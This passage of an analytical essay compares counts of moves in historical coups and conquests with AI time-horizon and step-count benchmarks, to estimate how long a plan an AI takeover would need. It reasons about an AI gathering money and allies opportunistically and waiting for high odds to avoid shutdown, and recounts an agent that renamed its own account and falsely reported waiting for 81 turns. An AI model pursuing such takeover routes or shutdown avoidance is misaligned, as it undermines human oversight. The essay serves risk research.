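Political scientists are arguing about a possible mistake of this kind. Little and Meng (2024) observed in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that most studies finding a worldwide decline in democracy rely on experts' judgement. According to Crasnow's summary of the dispute in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025), Little and Meng argue that such measures show more decline than objective ones do, and worry that expert bias may be the reason. If experts have become gloomier or stricter, the coder effect changes over time, and comparing 2012 with 2023 would be misleading even if the same people had rated both years.

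The gap between the two kinds of measure doesn't settle the matter, because objective indicators have their own errors and biases. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the idea more directly by surveying 334 V-Dem experts. They found that 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and that experts who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country. To test whether one view caused the other, they asked a random half of the experts about the world first. These experts rated the trend in their own country at 0.31 on average, against 0.35 for the rest, on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), but the difference was not statistically significant.

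Oddly, the question about the world did make experts less positive about whether restaurants in their country had improved, with an average of 0.63 compared with 0.71. The researchers think this suggests that experts are harder to sway on the subject they know.

The experiment is decent evidence against a large effect of this kind, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02. Changing the order of two questions is also a mild intervention for people who have been reading about democratic decline for years, and it can't show whether their standards have risen gradually. Having experts rate the same vignettes again several years later would test that better, though it would miss pessimism that affects only their judgement of real countries. Little and Meng write in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*,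 a reply to commentaries on their article, that they had wanted to start a debate about better research, not to settle how democracy has changed.

A team that spends several years counting moves could guard against drift in its coders' standards by mixing old and recent coups in every batch and including some that the coders have already counted.

### Language models applying codebooks

If one language model coded every case, differences between coders could not distort the comparison. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, tried this with 53 V-Dem questions about 171 countries, for less than €150. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, both now old. On average, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with V-Dem's at 0.64, and Llama's at 0.5.

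The models had strong coder effects. GPT-4o's ratings were 0.28 points lower than V-Dem's on average, and roughly 80% of countries were rated too low by V-Dem's standard. Llama's ratings were 0.5 points higher on average, and 97% of countries were rated too high. Averaging the two models' ratings reduced the difference from V-Dem to about 0.1 points, but only because their errors happened to be in opposite directions, which nobody could have known beforehand.

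Both models nearly matched V-Dem where the human experts agreed, and differed from it more where the experts disagreed. So coding every case with one model would not cancel the coder effect when comparing an easy case with a hard one. The same problem could affect a comparison between a well-documented coup and an obscure one.

More recent models do better on simpler tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three human coders do yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another, and they disagreed most about the texts that also divided the humans. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, the humans agreed more with one another and with the models.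 This is good evidence that current models can apply a clear rule to a given passage. Counting moves is harder because the coder first has to decide where each move begins and ends.

Agreement with human labels doesn't prove that a model is following the codebook. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested four small open models on news reports of political events. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases to a bare list of categories raised the models' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.457 to 0.633. But reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the answers, even though accuracy hardly moved, from 0.619 to 0.625. A model that counted moves could likewise report the same total under two versions of a prompt but mark different moves.

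Tai and Li propose reading a sample of the texts on which a model and a human coder disagree and sorting them by cause. The model's label may violate a clear rule, the human label may be wrong, the codebook may be ambiguous, or the case may need a new rule. Tai and Li tried this on the summit codebook and on one for political violence in Pakistan, and correcting ambiguous wording reduced errors on new texts in both cases.

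Repeated runs of one model reduce the noise in the log model but leave the coder effect unchanged, because they are not independent readings. A model can give the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) reports average alphas of 0.764 to 0.917 between runs of the same model using categories it had devised itself, but only 0.661 to 0.724 between different models. Even these figures need careful reading, because the study counted it as agreement when two runs both left a passage uncoded, and the models left between a quarter and two fifths of the passages uncoded.

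Agreement between different models is better evidence than agreement between repeated runs of one model, but different models aren't fully independent. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) points out that models often share political leanings, so a panel of them can have a high alpha and still make the same errors. Models trained on the same popular histories of Pizarro might all leave out the four lost columns.

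## Comparing historical counts with the length of an AI plan

Even if every coder agreed that a typical coup took 15 moves, nobody could compare that number directly with what an AI system can do. Researchers who test AI systems measure the length of a task in hours of human work, in steps completed without a mistake, or in the fewest actions needed to complete it. A task can be long by one of these measures and short by another.

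### Hours, steps and actions

METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR usually defines a task's length as the average time of those who succeed. An AI agent tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

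The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and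 found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Horizons may be far shorter for ordinary work than for tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the extrapolations from a separate capability index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But a coup involves rumours and reluctant officers, so it is surely more like messy office work than a self-contained software problem.

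Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, count steps instead of hours. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, then named words and asked for a running total of their numbers. Looking up one number and adding it is one step. The models had nothing to plan, because the researchers told them which word came next. A model's horizon is the step at which its chance of having made no mistakes drops below one half. The open model Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right but reached its horizon within 15 steps. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, managed more than 2,100 steps in a single answer, though both models are now old.

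HORIZON, the benchmark in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), defines a task's length as the minimum number of effective actions under an ideal policy, meaning a perfect way of choosing what to do next. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, from the first search to the checkout. The length doesn't depend on how a particular agent performs, so a simple task is still short even if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one part.

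Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run in which such measures diverge widely. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. The two that mattered were renaming the account and sending the message, which were the only ones that changed anything outside the agent.

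### Which measure a historical count resembles

| What researchers count in AI work | Closest historical equivalent |
|---|---|
| Hours a skilled person would need | Hours the plotters spent preparing and carrying out the coup |
| Steps completed without a mistake | Orders carried out correctly under a plan that somebody else supplied |
| Fewest actions that would be enough | Moves left after removing every failure and detour |
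| All the agent's actions | Everything the leader did, including reading reports and waiting |
| Changes the agent made to the outside world | Operations, or changes of control |

A count of operations most resembles the two outside changes in the Alex Turner run, because historians mostly write about what leaders did to the world around them and seldom mention the time they spent waiting. A count of orders is somewhat closer to the 98 actions, but it still leaves out most of what the leader did.

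HORIZON uses the minimum number of operations a task requires, whereas historical counts record the operations people actually carried out. Wang, Wen and colleagues distinguish the horizon that a task requires from the one that a run realises, and note that repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. The 20 operations counted for Peru include four columns of reinforcements that never arrived, which an ideal planner wouldn't have sent. Finding the minimum would mean working out which moves the conquerors could have skipped, which raises all the difficulties of the but-for test. A failed attempt, such as the nine operations on the night of martial law in Seoul, is even less informative because it can't show how many operations would have been enough.

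Hours are no easier to compare. Suppose a colonel and five other officers meet for two hours a week for forty weeks, then seize power in nine hours. The meetings take 80 hours, or 480 if each officer's time is counted separately. None of these three numbers is clearly the right one to compare with a 27-hour horizon. METR's figures also measure how long tasks take people with little background knowledge of them, such as new hires. An officer who has known the garrison for twenty years might work out in one evening what would take a newcomer months.

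Counts of orders also leave out the work of subordinates. When the colonel tells a captain to take the airport, a hundred soldiers find the road, deal with the guards and get past the locked gate. An AI that could delegate to people or other AI agents might need about as many orders as the colonel. If it had to do everything itself, the thirty orders would represent only a small part of the work.

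The measures also treat simultaneous work differently. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them at once. HORIZON adds up the actions in independent tasks and allows for extra actions to coordinate them. Four companies capturing four buildings at dawn would therefore be a longer task than one company capturing one building under HORIZON's method, but hardly longer under METR's.

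### Success rates at the same grain

We can infer little about a plan's difficulty from its number of moves unless we also know how likely each move is to work. A plan that needs five independent moves, each 90% likely to work, has a 59% chance of success, however finely a coder divides the moves. If the coder splits each move into ten orders, each order must succeed about 98.95% of the time, because 0.9 to the power of 1/10 is 0.9895.

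| Plan | Parts | Chance that each part works | Chance that all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five moves | 5 | 90% | 59% |
| The same five moves, each split into ten orders | 50 | 98.95% | 59% |
| Fifty moves, each as hard as one of the original five | 50 | 90% | 0.5% |

The same arithmetic applies to an AI's step count. Sinha and colleagues show that if every step has the same chance p of success and one error ruins the task, the number of steps an AI can complete at a success rate s is about

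ln(s) / ln(p).

For a 50% success rate, this gives 6.6 moves if p is 0.9 and 66 orders if p is 0.9895. Both figures describe the same ability. Someone who knows only that an AI can manage 66 steps and that a certain coup took 15 moves could therefore overestimate the AI's chance of carrying out the coup. The chance is 85% if each move is one step, but 21% if each move contains ten steps.

The formula also shows why small improvements in the success rate per step can matter so much. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. An AI doubles its horizon by raising its success rate per step from p to the square root of p, for example from 90% to 94.9%, and doubles it again by reaching 97.4%. Its horizon could therefore quickly overtake a fixed historical count while its performance on single steps hardly seemed to change.

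Coup records rarely provide the success rates for individual moves that the human side of the comparison needs. Singh found that about half of coups fail. That result would fit a typical coup of five equally difficult moves, each with an 87% chance of success, or one of fifty such moves, each with a 98.6% chance.

### Success rates on longer tasks

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. One reason to expect this pattern is that longer tasks have more steps, and failing at any step could end the attempt.

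Under this model, the horizon for a success rate of p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon for a success rate of q. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

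Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes him as concluding that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", the hazard rate being the chance of failing at a given moment if the agent hasn't failed yet. A common curve for this pattern gives a success rate of

2^(−(t/h)^k),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and k is a number below 1. If k is exactly 1, the formula becomes the half-life model. Other researchers' estimates put k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and at about 0.37 for humans. The difference is large on tasks well beyond the 50% horizon:

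| Value of k | Success at twice the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 6% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 41% | 20% |

An AI attempting a takeover ten times as long as its horizon could therefore have a one in a thousand or a one in sixteen chance of succeeding, depending on which curve holds, though neither estimate is very reliable.

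The curve may not describe what happens during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that a success rate averaged over many tasks can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works or the benchmark just mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones, with equal numbers of both. It succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks, 25% of ten-hour tasks and 12.5% of twenty-hour tasks. The hazard is constant for each kind of task, but the overall hazard seems to fall because nearly all the successes beyond ten hours are on easy tasks.

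METR's results suggest that such differences between tasks matter. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to the odds on any particular task. A takeover might be a task that an AI could do every time or one that it could never do.

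### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying many probabilities can make almost anything look impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was an August 2015 forecast in which Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At a 50% chance for each stage, Trump's overall chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination the next year.

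Yudkowsky identified several mistakes that forecasters make when they break an outcome into stages. One is failing to estimate each stage's chance of success on the assumption that every earlier stage has succeeded. A candidate who has survived four stages, for example, is probably stronger than he first seemed. Even forecasters who know this tend to adjust too little when they only imagine the earlier successes. They can also forget that other routes may lead to the same result, so not every stage has to happen.

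All of these objections apply to the argument that AI takeover is unlikely because it would take fifty steps, each with a 90% chance of success. Suppose each of five moves in a coup has a 90% chance of success. If all five depend on one thing, such as whether the army secretly hates the president, they succeed or fail together and the plan has a 90% chance. If no two of them ever fail together, the plan has a 50% chance. The chance is 59% only if the moves are independent. With fifty moves, the plan's chance can be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

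Repairing errors can make an even bigger difference. If the plotters can retry each failed move once at the same odds, each move's chance of success rises from 90% to 99%, and a fifty-move plan's chance rises from 0.5% to 60.5%. Cortés made more than one attempt to take the Aztec capital, and Pizarro's side kept Cuzco despite losing four columns.

But repair requires somebody to notice the error and correct it in time. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model review 95 failed runs by six systems of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the error. This is weaker evidence against repair than it sounds, because a sample of failures excludes any run in which an agent fixed its mistake and finished the job.

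Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers and found that the model then made more mistakes. This happened even with larger models, but not with models that reasoned before answering. The effect matters only for plans that can survive some errors, because an agent that has made one mistake may be less able to correct it.

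The government also reacts during a seizure of power. A failed attack on a radio station can alert loyal regiments and persuade hesitant officers to stay at home, so a second attempt may have much worse odds than the first. Anyone who assumes that every failed move can be retried will therefore overestimate the plotters' chances, while anyone who multiplies fifty independent probabilities will probably underestimate them. A better estimate would account for what the plotters and the government would know at each stage and what each could still do.

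### Long sequences from short plans

Cortés and Pizarro improvised much of what they did, and a series of short plans can produce a long sequence of moves. A leader can look three moves ahead, make the first move, see what happens and plan again. If the leader does this forty times, a historian will count forty moves, although no plan contained more than three.

Choosing moves one at a time works best when each move leaves the leader better off and its success or failure is soon clear. The conquistadors' campaigns often met both conditions, since a victory brought allies and loot that were useful whatever happened next. Pizarro had been dead for three decades when Vilcabamba fell in 1572, so the full sequence of moves in Peru can't have followed any plan of his.

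An AI time horizon, like a historical count, can be large even when every plan is short. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to somebody who knows what has already been tried. A skilled programmer could spend 27 hours on such a job without planning more than an hour ahead. An AI that can do the job has shown that it can keep track of its work and persist, but not that it can foresee step 40 at step 1.

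HORIZON also measures compositional depth, which is closer to the complexity of a plan. It counts nested goals and points where the next action depends on a condition. For example, the instruction "If A is true, do B; otherwise do C; then combine the results" has a depth of 3. A task that runs straight from one action to the next has a depth of 1, however long it is. To measure this for a coup, a coder would need the plotters' contingency plans, which rarely survive.

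If long sequences can come from short plans, an AI might be dangerous well before it could write a forty-step plan for taking over a country. It could gather money, computers or allies one opportunity at a time. Unless it valued each gain for its own sake, it would still have to care about the eventual result, which requires what Carlsmith calls an adequate time horizon.

### Early moves that need foresight

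Some early moves make sense only if the leader already has later ones in mind. A colonel who recruits four officers takes a risk with each one, and gains nothing until all four act together on the fifth move. If he could look only three moves ahead, he would see three risks and no reward, and would never approach the first officer.

Some historical plans included moves that were useful only in combination. If the Seoul High Court is right about the purpose of Yoon's drone flights, they were pointless without the declaration of martial law. Afonso's plan to control trade across the Indian Ocean depended on holding several ports, because ships could sail around a single one. The need for surprise also favours planning, because an improviser's first move may alert the government before the improviser has thought of a second.

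Failed AI runs suggest that early choices can have late effects. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced each failure back to the earliest error that led to it. Half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 37 of the 88 runs that allowed a comparison, this error came before the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive. The reviewers looked for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, so the two methods can differ without either being wrong. A leader who looks only a few moves ahead could likewise make an early choice that dooms a coup much later.

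However, a leader can make a useful early move without foreseeing where it leads. An ambitious colonel might befriend other officers because officers with friends tend to do well. Conquistadors who had learnt from earlier expeditions that taking a ruler hostage worked didn't have to figure out all the consequences themselves. An AI trained on a great deal of history and strategy may have many such rules of thumb, and the more reliable they are, the less planning it needs to carry out a long sequence of moves.

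A coder can't tell from the moves alone whether the colonel recruited his friends for a coup or organised a coup because he had the friends. Settling this requires evidence from before the event, such as a dated order, a letter or a recorded conversation. Noh's notebook in the Seoul case would be good evidence if anyone could establish its date. Memoirs are less reliable, since leaders tend to overstate their planning after a success and understate it after a defeat.

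With good records, a coder could look for the longest chain of moves in which each move depended on the one before and the leader had the whole chain in mind when making the first move. A coup of twelve moves might contain a chain of only four. This count would usually be a minimum, because plotters try not to write things down. It would also miss plans they never had to use, unless the coder counted those separately.

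### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would have to divide the historical case and the AI's task into moves of the same size, and use success rates for moves of that size. If capturing an airport counts as one move, researchers need to know how often an AI can complete something equally difficult, not how often it can send one message correctly. The historical success rates would have to include failed attempts, and should take into account what had already happened in each case.

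Researchers would also need to treat wasted effort, simultaneous work and delegation the same way in both counts. They could compare the moves people actually made with the actions AI agents take, including retries, or estimate the minimum for both. Comparing a historical total that includes failures with an ideal minimum for an AI would make the AI's task look too easy. If the historical count includes the leader's orders but not the soldiers' actions, the comparison is fair only if the AI has subordinates as capable as the soldiers.

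Comparing how far ahead a leader and an AI can plan requires evidence about planning, which a time horizon in hours doesn't provide. The historical figure should be the longest chain of moves that the leader foresaw, and the AI's figure should come from a test in which early actions help only if the AI has anticipated later ones.

The required chance of success has to match too. Human plotters fail about half the time, so a 50% horizon is a natural choice. But an AI that expected people to shut it down after a failure might wait until it had a 90% chance. Under Ord's original half-life model, it would then need a 50% horizon about 6.6 times as long as its plan.

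Finally, the tasks have to be similar. Wang, Bai and colleagues note that agents controlling robots can break down after a few actions in a row, while agents using websites can handle about that many. Seizing power from a government that fights back differs from both tasks. Researchers could come closest to meeting these conditions by giving human teams and AI agents the same simulated power struggle, with live opponents, and having the same coders count the moves in both. They could then compare human and AI success rates with moves counted at the same level of detail, but only for a struggle in which nobody risked prison or death.
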